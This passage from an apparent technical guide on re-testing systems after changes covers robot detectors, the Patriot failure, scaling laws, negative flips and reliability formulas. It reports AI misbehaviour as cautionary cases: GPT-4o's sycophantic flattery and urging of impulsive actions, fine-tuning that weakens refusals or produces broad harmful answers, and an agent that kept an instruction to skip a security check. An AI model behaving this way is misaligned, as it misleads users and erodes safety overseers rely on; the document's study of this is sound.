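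A larger fleet may void the sign-off, depending on the criterion. If the criterion limits the risk to each worker, the sign-off can still hold, because a worker in a depot with one robot faces the same risk whether the firm has sold one robot or a thousand. If it limits the total number of people hurt, the failure rate has to fall as the fleet grows. The safety manager signed off on a failure rate per approach, and nobody at the firm has yet decided how many failures a year the whole fleet may have. The firm needs to decide that before shipping the robots, since a rate that is acceptable for one supervised prototype may be intolerable for a product.

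#### Shared faults

Multiplying gives the right average number of failures even if robots tend to fail together, but the average is then a poor guide to how many could fail on a bad day. If failures were independent, a fleet that averaged 200 a day would usually have between about 170 and 230. A fault in the software that all the robots share could instead cause no failures for months and then hundreds in an hour, for example when the clocks go back and every detector restarts at once.

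Shared faults also make backups less useful. Suppose the firm adds a second camera and detector to each robot, and each detector misses 1% of people. If the misses were independent, both would miss the same person only once in 10,000 approaches. But two copies of the same detector will probably both miss someone in dark clothes, so the combined miss rate could stay close to 1%. Ariane 5's backup navigation unit didn't help because it had the same fault as the main unit.

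#### Differences and interactions between units

Testing a single prototype also cannot show how much the robots differ from each other. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) calls an operational test a snapshot at best, partly because its results depend somewhat on the individual test articles. It advises testers to keep a separate history for each article. All but one of a new system's test articles might outperform the old system, and the exception could reveal an occasional manufacturing problem that an average would hide.

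The robot firm could spread its next 300 approaches over ten production robots instead of making them all with one. This would cost little more and could reveal a robot that does much worse than the others. Ten robots is still a small sample, so the test could miss a rare defect.

The prototype also never worked near another robot. Two robots in a narrow aisle may each wait for the other to pass, and block the way to a fire exit. One robot's lamp may dazzle another's camera, or 30 robots may overload the depot's wireless network. The fleet calculation leaves out these failures because they depend on how many robots share a building, not on how many the firm has sold. Even a thousand robots would not interfere with each other if each had its own depot, but 30 robots in one depot make 435 pairs that could. To find such problems, the firm has to test as many robots together as any customer will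 use in one building.

### Longer use and the Patriot at Dhahran

At 20 approaches a day, the prototype's 299 stops amount to about 15 days of service. A robot that works every day for five years will make 36,500 approaches. The National Research Council points out that operational tests are too short to detect fatigue, ageing and environmental effects well, but that testers can often measure wear, such as that on tyre treads and machine-gun barrels, before it causes a failure.

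If the robot's brake pads lose 0.02 millimetres during the 299 stops and can safely lose 2 millimetres, they should last about 29,900 stops, or roughly four years. This assumes the pads wear at a steady rate, which the engineers can check by measuring them again after a few thousand stops.

Software can perform worse the longer it runs without a restart, as happened to the Patriot, an American air defence system, during the 1991 Gulf War. According to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), engineers originally designed the system for use in Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound. It was supposed to move often to avoid detection and operate for only a few hours in one place. In Saudi Arabia and Israel, the Army used it to defend fixed sites against Scud missiles, which flew at about five times the speed of sound.

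After the Patriot's radar detected a missile, the computer predicted where the missile would appear next and looked only in that area, called the *range gate*. The prediction depended on the missile's velocity and the time of the last detection. The system's clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number. The computer lost a little precision when it converted this number, because its registers held only 24 bits. The resulting error grew in proportion to the time since the last restart.

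| Hours since restart | Clock error in seconds | Shift of the range gate in metres |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

On 11 February 1991, the office in charge of the Patriot received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. The system would lose a Scud at a shift of 50%. Because the shift grew steadily, it would reach that limit after about 20 hours, but the officials did not work this out from the data. They thought the Israeli experience was unusual and assumed that other users ran their systems for shorter periods.

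They did correct the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not say how long that was. Turning the system off and on again, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock.

On 25 February, the Patriot battery protecting the air base at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours when its radar looked in the wrong place for an incoming Scud, and the battery never fired. The missile hit a barracks and killed 28 Americans. It wounded another 97 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. The corrected software reached Dhahran the next day. The Army later ran an endurance test to check that long running times caused no other problems.

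Here officials had a measurement, a steady trend and a known limit, and extrapolating from them would have been correct. The danger arose because they relied instead on an assumption about how people were using the system. American commanders had also declined to attach data recorders, fearing they might shut the system down, so the Army needed Israeli recordings to find the problem.

The robot firm should record how long the prototype ran between restarts. If the engineers switched it off every evening, the test doesn't show how a robot would perform over a month without a restart. For instance, a log file could fill the robot's storage in the third week and slow down the detector.

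### Predicting a large AI model from small ones

Training a large language model is expensive, so developers train small ones first and try to predict how the large one will perform. They fit a curve, called a *scaling law*, that relates performance to the size of the training run. They often measure that size in FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations the training takes.

These curves work well for *loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word. But a lower loss doesn't reliably mean better performance on a particular task, which is what customers care about. Engineers can also derive the law for a ship's wave-making from physics, whereas a scaling law for a language model is a curve that has fitted the results so far.

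#### The dispute over abrupt abilities

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described abilities that small models lacked but that appeared abruptly in larger ones. If every small model scores close to zero on a test, developers have no trend from which to predict a larger model's score. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that such jumps can come from the way researchers score the answers.

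Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. If the model gets each step right half the time, it solves about 0.1% of the problems. At 80% per step it solves 11%, and at 95% it solves 60%. Even if the model improves gradually at each step, its score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply.

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) also cites a 2024 analysis by Du and colleagues that links some of the jumps to real thresholds in the loss. Both explanations could be right for different tasks.

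A jump matters for a sign-off even if it comes from the scoring, because the customer needs all ten steps to be right. Similarly, the Patriot's clock error grew smoothly, but the system went from tracking Scuds to losing them at around 20 hours. Gradual change is a useful warning only to someone who measures it and knows the limit.

#### How large the errors are

Krajewski and colleagues, who worked at Apple, found a simple formula for a model's score on a benchmark:

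−log *Q* = *A* / *C*^α

*Q* is the share of correct answers, adjusted for guessing on multiple-choice tests, and *C* is the training compute. *A* and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. If α is 0.3, ten times the compute roughly halves the left-hand side, which raises a score of 50% to about 71%.

They fitted the formula to smaller training runs and predicted the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error across 12 benchmarks was about 2 percentage points, but the error on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 5.6 points. They kept the ratio of training text to model size fixed. They also left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, so the method needs small models that can already do some of the task.

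In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) predicted a large model's score using smaller models that can't solve the tasks without help. They gave each smaller model hints, such as the first part of a worked solution, and measured how its score rose as the hints became more generous. They then fitted one curve relating score to model size and amount of help, and used it to predict the large model's score with no hints.

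One test used models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOPs to predict the GSM8K score of a model trained with 1,000 times as much compute. The large model scored 25.9%. The prediction made with hints was within 3 points, while an ordinary scaling law's prediction was 13 points too low. Across several families of models and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3 points.

The main comparisons exclude families in which even the largest model scored zero without hints, since predicting zero would be trivial. But a developer whose small models all score zero doesn't know in advance whether the large one will too.

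Developers may also want to predict a finished model's performance from an early *checkpoint*, a saved version of its learned parameters. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that does this using the changes in accuracy over earlier checkpoints. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard curve. Unlike a curve that only rises, it can also handle tasks where performance levels off or gets worse as models grow.

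*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined existing data and found that task performance closely fitted a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend. This is compatible with the Apple results, because Apple trained all its models in much the same way. A developer who changes the training data between the small models and the large one can't count on an error as small as 2 points.

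#### Why a sign-off needs more

Even an error of 2 percentage points may be too much. If a scaling law predicts that a model will handle 99% of requests correctly, an error that size could mean that it fails on 3% instead of 1%, three times as often. *Signal and Noise* (2025) measures a scaling law's error relative to the true score, which in this case would be an error of only about 2%. Someone certifying that failures are rare should measure the error relative to the failure rate.

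Predictions from small models are better suited to choosing between designs than to signing off the final model. A developer comparing two sets of training data only needs the resulting models to rank the same way at a larger scale, but the person signing off needs to know whether the final model meets the limit.

Even when a prediction of average performance is accurate, performance on individual tasks can also get worse. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's average result on a set of programming problems from models trained with as little as a thousandth of the compute, but found that performance on individual problems did not always improve with scale. For a task such as refusing to help with a dangerous request, the trend on that task matters more than the average.

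The benchmarks in these studies test knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, so none of the studies measures how well small models predict safety behaviour. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest that scaling laws for tasks could help safety teams anticipate when larger models will acquire dangerous capabilities. Such forecasts would be useful for planning tests, but they would not predict whether a model that can do something harmful will do it.

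A small model may also pass a safety test only because it isn't capable enough to fail. If it can't write working malware, passing is no evidence that a larger model will refuse to write it. An early checkpoint may likewise lack the abilities and later training that shape how the finished model responds. The developer therefore has to run the safety tests on the finished model, just as a shipyard runs a speed trial on the finished ship.

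### When extrapolation is sound

An extrapolation needs a law that is known to hold over the whole range from the tests to the product. The law for a ship's waves is based on physics and has been used for more than a century. The friction formula has less theory to support it, but shipbuilders know roughly how large its error can be because they have compared predictions with many sea trials. A curve that fits one family of AI models has no such record for the next family.

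The engineers also need tests at several scales. A straight line fits any two points, so it takes at least a third to show that the line is wrong. A good check is to set aside the largest test, predict its result from the smaller ones, and compare the two. If the prediction is off by 10%, a prediction for something much larger will probably be off by more.

Even a law that passes this check can fail if a new effect appears at a scale between the largest test and the product. The form factor works only while water flows smoothly along the hull. Korkmaz found that the usual calculation is inaccurate if the flow separates from the stern, as it can when a ship's flat stern sits deep in the water. Engineers can look for such changes by listing whatever could overheat, overflow, fill up or run out as the system grows, and estimating when each would happen.

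The robot firm could test one robot, then five, then 30 in the same depot, and leave them running for a month. Suppose the delay on the wireless network grows slowly up to five robots but is far longer than predicted with 30. If the other tests succeed, the safety manager can still sign off depots with up to five robots, require a restart at least once a month, and postpone approval of larger depots until the engineers have found the cause of the delay.

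## Re-testing a machine-learning model after a change

The safety manager still has to deal with the detector, which the engineers quantised to fit a cheaper chip. Tracing that change led to every test that uses the detector. Tracing almost any change to a learned model gives the same result, so engineers can't pick out a few relevant tests as they can for ordinary software.

### Why engineers can't confine the change

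Programmers divide ordinary software into modules so that they can change one without changing the others. A detector uses largely the same parameters for every image, and training adjusts them all together, so it has no separate module for detecting people at dusk.

A toy detector with only two parameters, *a* and *b*, shows the problem. It gives each object a score, and the robot stops if the score is at least 2:

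score = *a* × contrast + *b* × height

At first *a* is 2 and *b* is 1. The robot keeps stopping for a lamp post, so the engineers retrain the detector, which lowers *b* to 0.7.

| Object | Contrast | Height | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person in daylight | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.60 | 2.36 |
| Person at dusk | 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.20 | 1.84 |
| Lamp post | 0.4 | 1.5 | 2.30 | 1.85 |

The robot now ignores the lamp post and still stops for the person in daylight, but it no longer stops for the person at dusk. The engineers didn't intend to change its behavior at dusk. A real detector has millions of parameters, so nobody can work out these side effects by hand.

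Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google named this problem "Changing Anything Changes Everything" in their 2015 paper *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. They applied the principle to a model's inputs, training data, learning settings and "essentially every other possible tweak". If an input has always been slightly wrong, the model has probably adapted to the error, so correcting the input without telling anyone can make the model worse. This happened with the second supplier's camera, whose original infrared filter was better than the prototype's and made the detector miss more people at night.

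One remedy is to train several models separately and combine their answers, which Sculley and colleagues recommend for problems that divide naturally into parts. But the combination often works well only because the models make different mistakes. Improving one model can make the whole system less accurate if more of its remaining mistakes are the same mistakes the other models make.

The principle means that any output could change, though not every output necessarily will. Engineers have to measure how many change and which ones.

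### Retraining and negative flips

A retrained model usually makes fewer mistakes than the old one, but some of them are new. A case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong is called a *negative flip*. The change in accuracy is the difference between two shares of the test cases:

change in accuracy = share newly right − share newly wrong

The average is therefore a poor measure of how many cases an update broke. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) gives a toy example of two updates with the same net effect, where one breaks one of ten cases and the other breaks three.

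Retraining a model with the same design and data is about as small an update as a firm can make, but it still produces negative flips. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two image classifiers that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. Both scored 78.3%, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. Replacing one with the other would introduce errors on about 5.2% of the images and correct errors on about as many.

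Language models show the same pattern. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested five updates of freely downloadable models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table gives their results on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. "Lost" is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model got wrong.

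| Update | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro lost | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | +2.1 points | 29.3% | +3.1 points | 2.6% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | −0.6 | 29.1% | +4.8 | 8.1% |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | +1.8 | 28.3% | +12.7 | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2 to 2.5 | +8.2 | 27.4% | +9.2 | 4.2% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | +14.2 | 24.7% | +35.6 | 4.9% |

Lucky guesses inflate the MMLU-Pro losses. The models had to answer without working through the problem, and the old versions got only 28% to 42% right. With up to ten options per question, a model that guesses blindly on 2,000 questions gets about 200 right, and its successor will lose most of those. Luck explains much less of the loss on GSM8K, where the model has to produce a number. Mistral's update still lost nearly a quarter of the old version's correct answers there, even though its average score rose by almost 13 points.

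Asking each question several times separates real change from luck. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, put 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions to each model ten times and counted a change only if it was larger than the random variation between runs. Average accuracy rose by 2.8 points from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, but the new model did reliably better on 306 questions and reliably worse on 254. Many of these questions went from almost always being answered correctly to almost always being answered incorrectly, or the reverse. Qwen 3 also got worse at law, and Llama 3.1 got worse at physics, although both improved overall.

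*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that an update can break cases that the old model classified with high confidence, as well as borderline ones. Engineers therefore can't catch every flip by watching only the borderline cases. The paper adds that flips are most likely when a classifier has to learn new categories. So if the robot firm taught its detector to recognise pallet trucks, it would have good reason to re-test it on pedestrians.

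Developers can reduce flips by changing how they train the new model. Yan and colleagues penalised the new model for departing from the old one, with a heavier penalty on images the old one had classified correctly. This cut negative flips from 6.4% of all images to 2.4% and left the error rate almost unchanged. A firm that retrains often should consider a similar penalty, but it still has to find the remaining flips.

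### Fine-tuning and safety behaviour

*Fine-tuning* is further training of a model on new data, usually to make it better at one job. A company might fine-tune a general model on its old billing conversations. This can change how the model responds to dangerous requests, even though the conversations contain none, because the model's refusals depend on the same parameters as its billing answers and nothing in the new data trains the model to keep refusing.

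Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, cite work by Qi and colleagues showing that even benign fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety. The company's model could therefore handle billing better but refuse harmful requests less reliably, and the billing tests would show only the improvement.

The effect can also spread well beyond the subject of the training data. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code without telling the user also began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. The effect did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The code was just as insecure in both cases, so someone who inspected only the code couldn't have predicted the difference.

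Reviewing the new data is therefore no substitute for repeating the safety tests. The company should repeat all of them after fine-tuning, including those on subjects the new data doesn't cover.

### Quantisation

Quantisation rounds each parameter to the nearest of a limited number of values. If the parameters lie between −1 and 1, an 8-bit format has 256 values about 0.008 apart, so rounding moves a parameter by at most 0.004. A 4-bit format has only 16 values, so rounding can move a parameter by up to about 0.07.

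Most of these errors cancel out, so a quantised model's average score may hardly change, but cases just above the threshold are at risk. Suppose rounding moves the toy detector's scores by up to 0.1. A person who scores 2.6 will still be detected, but one who scores 2.05 may fall below the threshold of 2 and be missed. People with low scores often have something in common, such as dark clothes or poor light, so performance can drop sharply for one group even when the average drops only slightly.

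Engineers often quantise a model's intermediate values as well as its parameters. They run sample images through the model to choose the range that the number format will cover. If they took all the samples at noon and midnight, the range may not suit images taken at dusk.

The amount of rounding also matters, so a test at one precision doesn't necessarily cover another. Cacioli ran all his models in a format of about five bits and left open whether individual answers would be equally stable in other formats. A firm that has tested an 8-bit model and wants to ship a 4-bit one should treat the switch as a new change.

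### Changed prompts and tools

A company can change a model's behaviour by editing the system prompt, which is part of the input to every request, without altering any parameters. Anthropic did this when it added a line about the length of answers.

Even the layout of a prompt can affect a model's accuracy. Zhao cites a study by Sclar and colleagues in which the accuracy of an older model, LLaMA-2-13B, differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. That was the most extreme case and doesn't show how often real users run into such differences, but it is a good reason to re-test after an edit that looks cosmetic.

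A prompt that works well with one model may not suit the next. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had successive models grade how well passages of text answered search queries, changing only the model and keeping the prompts fixed, and compared the grades with human ones. When GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini, exact agreement with the human graders fell from 55.8% to 35.6% under a simple prompt. Under a prompt that used a list of questions as a rubric, it rose from 39.0% to 45.1%. A company could not have learned from the model's general benchmark scores whether the update would help or harm its own product.

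An instruction added for one task can also affect other tasks long afterwards. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on a system that revises its own agent's instructions. A contaminated set of test tasks led the system to add a standing instruction to skip a security check on websites. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further development on clean tasks.

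Giving a model new tools changes the consequences of its errors. A support assistant that misreads a refund policy gives a customer bad advice, but if the company later lets it issue payments, the same misreading can result in a wrong payment. Even if the error rate hasn't changed, the old test of the assistant's answers doesn't cover its payments. More tools also give the model more chances to choose the wrong one, so the company should repeat the old tasks with the new tools available.

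### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, even though the updated model had passed its re-test. The company rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's second account of the incident, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

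The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal. In the last stage of training, OpenAI rates the model's responses with a set of reward signals and adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely. The new signal came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

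The company ran these checks before the release:

| Check | Result | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good | No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | The update met the bar for release | They focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said the model felt slightly off | Nobody had flagged sycophancy as something to look for |
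| A trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like it | Its measures weren't detailed enough to show sycophancy |

The user trial was also not fully independent of the model's training, because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down counts and OpenAI had just trained the model on the same kind of feedback. A model that had learned to get approval by agreeing with people would do well in such a trial.

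OpenAI's managers relied on good test results despite the experts' unease, which the company later called the wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new problems. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account that OpenAI published that week. In it, the company blamed the problem on giving too much weight to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

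In the second account, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy to its release tests and to let behavioural problems, such as deception and unreliability, block a release even when it can't measure them precisely. It also concluded that "There's no such thing as a 'small' launch", and admitted that it hadn't announced the update because it had expected the changes to be subtle.

These accounts come from the company that made the mistake, and its explanation of the cause was provisional. But the list of checks is useful whatever the cause was. Repeating every test the company had would not have caught the problem, because none of them checked for it. The experts who talked to the model freely came closest to finding it.

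### A re-test procedure

A re-test has to check for damage in areas with no obvious connection to the change. These five steps do that with reasonable effort.

| Step | What it catches | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Repeat the whole safety suite on the exact release build | Weakened refusals, damage from quantisation, wrong settings | Computing time, and people to judge answers that a program can't score |
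| 2. Compare the old and new versions case by case | New errors hidden by gains elsewhere | Keeping the old version available and running each case several times |
| 3. Report the results by subgroup | Errors concentrated in one subject, place or group of people | Labelling the cases and collecting enough from rare groups |
| 4. Add fresh cases | A model that has been fitted to the old test | Writing or recording new cases for each release |
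| 5. Test the complete product | Faults that involve prompts, tools, filters, timing or brakes | Staff time and physical trials |

The release build has to be final before step 1. If the engineers test a retrained model and then quantise it, or test three improvements separately and then combine them, they haven't tested what they will ship. Editing the system prompt after testing starts also makes a new build, so settling the prompt first avoids repeating the tests.

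Step 2 needs repeated runs if the model's answers vary from run to run. Cacioli compared single answers from Llama 3 and 3.1 and missed 179 of the 425 questions on which the models had reliably changed. Of the 329 questions the comparison flagged, 83 showed no reliable change. Three runs per question would have made the scores fairly dependable. Someone should then read the newly failed cases, because a spelling mistake and a dangerous answer each count as one failure.

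The engineers must also score both versions in the same way. Many firms use another language model as the judge, and its maker may update it between the two tests. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five version changes in models that grade essays and found that all five changed how severely the model graded. If the old judge is no longer available, the firm can use the new one to rescore the old version's saved answers.

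This is one reason to save the outputs of every test as well as the model's name. During the same study, a provider restricted access to one of the older judges. The researchers noticed within hours because they kept sending it a few fixed prompts whose answers they already knew. Any customer of a hosted model can run the same cheap check.

For step 3, the firm should choose the subgroups before it sees the results. If it tests 20 independent groups and treats any difference with less than a 5% probability of happening by chance as real, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 64%. The firm should run more test cases on any group with a surprising result before acting on it. If the possible harm is serious enough, it should stop the release while it runs them.

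In step 4, the firm also has to run the old version on the fresh cases, because otherwise a lower score could mean only that the new cases are harder. Zhao also warns against confusing tests meant to find faults with tests meant to estimate how often failures will happen. Hard and unusual cases are good for finding faults, but a failure rate has to be estimated from cases that resemble normal use. A firm can run both kinds of test if it reports their results separately.

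Step 5 should include some unscripted testing. The firm asks experienced people to use the product as a customer would, tells them what has changed, and lets them delay the release if something seems wrong. This is slow and subjective, but it may be the only way to find a problem nobody has written a test for.

### The case for testing less after small updates

Many developers would object that this is too much work for a minor update. They may release one every few weeks, and a full re-test delays improvements, including safety fixes. Most answers also stay the same. Cacioli found no reliable change on 79% of questions between Llama 3 and 3.1, or on 72% between Qwen 2.5 and 3. Three of the five updates that Sheng and Lu tested lost fewer than 5% of their correct answers on GSM8K.

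The argument from stability has two weaknesses. First, many of Cacioli's stable questions were always right or always wrong in both versions, so they couldn't show much change. Second, a safety sign-off can depend on a few cases. If a model that refused 99.5% of dangerous requests now refuses 98%, nearly all its answers are the same, but it complies with four times as many of the requests.

Developers also can't tell from the size of an update how much it will break. Sheng and Lu class the move from Llama 3 to 3.1 as a minor update and the move from Qwen 2.5 to 3 as a new generation. Both lost almost the same share of correct answers on MMLU-Pro, but on a harder set of mathematics problems, the minor update lost 20% of its correct answers and the new generation only 5.2%.

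If developers could predict which cases will flip, they could test only those, but Sheng and Lu found no signal that worked best everywhere. They tried several, including the new model's confidence and the difference between the probabilities that the two versions assign to the same words. Confidence did well on multiple-choice questions, but much of that depended on knowing in advance which answers the old model had got right. In another experiment, they sent the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. The better signal caught only 29% to 40% of the flips in the three updates they tried, and only one update had a clear net gain in accuracy.

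All of this evidence comes from fairly small models. Larger ones may be more stable, but the results for GPT and Gemini models suggest that the problem doesn't disappear. Yu and colleagues found that Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite graded more passages correctly than version 3.1, but in 5.7% of all cases it was wrong where version 3.1 had been right.

Cost is a good reason to skip some of the steps, but not all. Cacioli produced 80,000 answers from four models on a single desktop graphics card. Large models cost far more to run, but automated tests are still usually the cheapest part of a re-test. A developer can reasonably save on human judgement and physical trials, which are more expensive. After a small update, it could run the whole automated suite, compare the results case by case, and hold a short unscripted trial. It could then repeat the longer human tests only if these checks showed a change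 or if several updates had accumulated since the last full campaign. Zhao suggests a similar mix of light monitoring and occasional full tests.

This compromise suits a product whose errors do little harm and are easy to reverse. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o in about a day. The robot firm can also restore an old detector, but that doesn't undo the harm to anyone the robot has already hit.

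### The robot's quantised detector

The engineers give the quantised detector its own version number and freeze the production build. They replace the filter in the second supplier's camera with the leakier one, which lets through the infrared light the detector relies on at night. They record 4,000 approaches with this camera, then run the same images through the full-precision detector and the quantised one. One run of each is enough because both detectors always produce the same output for the same image.

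| Light | Approaches | Found by full-precision detector | Found by quantised detector | Newly missed | Newly found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 2,400 | 2,385 | 2,394 | 2 | 11 |
| Night, with lamps on | 1,200 | 1,188 | 1,194 | 3 | 9 |
| Dusk, before the lamps come on | 400 | 397 | 382 | 16 | 1 |
| All | 4,000 | 3,970 | 3,970 | 21 | 21 |

Both detectors find 99.25% of the people, so a report that gave only the average would show no change. The case-by-case comparison shows 21 new misses, and the breakdown by subgroup shows that 16 of them happened at dusk, where the miss rate rose from 0.75% to 4.5%. If the two detectors were equally good at dusk, a split as uneven as 16 new misses to 1 new detection would happen only about once in 3,600 trials.

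The share of people the detector misses now depends heavily on the depot's hours. Only a tenth of the approaches in these recordings happen at dusk. Another customer might change shifts at sunset, so that 40% of approaches happen at dusk and the rest are split evenly between day and night. The quantised detector would then miss about 2% of people, twice the limit in the sign-off.

The engineers find that they had chosen the quantised detector's range of values from images taken at noon and midnight. At dusk, the difference between a dark jacket and a grey wall was smaller than one rounding step. They had also lowered the detection threshold slightly to make up for the rounding, which explains the gains by day and night. A lower threshold can make the robot stop for things that aren't people, so they also check the false stops.

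The engineers add dusk images to the sample and quantise the detector again. The new build may have changed the daytime results as well as those at dusk, so they run all 4,000 recordings through it. They also record new approaches in a different depot, with people and clothes that weren't used to adjust the detector, and run both detectors on those recordings.

The recordings can't show whether the robot stops in time, because the cheaper chip is slower and gets hot. So the last step is to install the new build in a production robot and have people walk in front of it by day, at dusk and at night. If the firm can't wait for those trials, it could ship the robots with a rule that they park themselves from sunset until the lamps come on. The sign-off would have to include that rule, and the engineers would have to test that the robots follow it.

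## Working out how much new testing is needed

The robot firm still has to test its final production build with people in front of it. Each test takes staff time and carries some risk, so the safety manager wants to know the minimum number needed. That number depends on the failure rate the firm has to rule out and on how much of the earlier evidence it can still use.

### The formula for trials without a failure

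If a system succeeds on each independent trial with probability *R*, it succeeds on *n* trials in a row with probability *R*ⁿ. The testers choose *n* so that a system no better than *R* would have only a small chance of a clean run. With a confidence of *C*, that chance can be at most 1 − *C*:

*R*ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*

Taking logarithms gives the number of trials, rounded up:

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*)

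To show 95% reliability with 95% confidence, *n* is 58.4, so the testers need 59 clean trials. For 99% reliability, *n* is 298.07, which rounds up to the prototype's 299. Cutting the permitted failure rate to a tenth requires about ten times as many trials. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* gives a requirement of one failure in 1,000 demands for the protection software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The formula would require 2,995 clean trials.

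Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that 95% confidence means a system worse than the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing every test. It doesn't mean that the system has a 95% probability of meeting the limit.

The formula assumes independent trials, realistic conditions and an unchanged system. Trials are often not independent, because software tends to fail on runs of similar inputs. In a model that Salako and Zhao use, a failure makes another failure on the next trial more likely. If a robot fails on 1% of approaches overall, and half of its failures are followed immediately by another, it has a 22% chance of getting through 299 approaches without a failure, instead of the 5% it would have if trials were independent. The firm would need 591 approaches to bring that chance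 down to 5%.

Test conditions are realistic if the mix of approaches in the test matches the mix in the depot. Testers can include extra hard cases, as Zhao notes, if they weight the results to match normal use, but the simple formula then no longer applies. The last assumption also rules out changes during the test. If the engineers adjust the detector after 150 clean approaches and then run 149 more, they have run two short tests on two different versions of the robot.

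### How much the old trials count

After a change, the firm can treat the prototype's 299 clean trials in three ways.

| Treatment of the old trials | What they count as | New clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| Discard them | 0 | 299 |
| Count each as half a trial | 149.5 | 149 |
| Count them in full | 299 | 0 |

The middle row starts from the unrounded requirement of 298.07 and subtracts 149.5, which leaves 148.57.

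IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, is close to the first row because it accepts a record of past use only for an identical system under identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, have some sympathy with the objection that this is too harsh. A small change can badly reduce reliability but rarely does, so the old record is only a little less relevant. They add that working out how much less is the hard part.

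We can't get that number from the trials. The old ones all happened before the change, so they contain no information about its effect. The new ones might reveal a large effect, but they could easily miss a moderate one. If the change has raised the failure rate to 1%, the robot still has a 22% chance of making 149 clean approaches and passing. By themselves, those 149 approaches show only that the failure rate is below 2%, and the rest of the claim depends on the weight.

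The weight is therefore an engineering judgement, and the firm should write it down, with its reasons, before the new trials begin. Otherwise it may be tempted to pick whichever weight makes the results sufficient. The firm should also show how the number of new trials required changes with the weight. If a reviewer could reasonably argue for any weight from 0.3 to 0.7, the number ranges from 209 at 0.3 to 89 at 0.7, and the firm should run 209.

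It is often better to separate the results a change affects from those it doesn't than to discount all the evidence. If the only change were a new tyre, the firm could keep the detection results in full and re-measure only the stopping distances. Giving every trial half weight would undervalue the detection results and overvalue the old stopping distances.

The 299 stops should have a weight of zero for the production robot, because every one of them depended on the camera, the chip and the detector, and all three have changed.

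### When the new system is probably better

Engineers usually replace a system because they think the new one is better. A weight doesn't account for that belief, but Bayesian inference can. The assessor starts with a *prior*, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updates it as test results arrive. But few assessors can justify a complete prior for one system, let alone for two related ones.

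Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, ask for much less. In the simplest useful version of their method, called *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only two beliefs:

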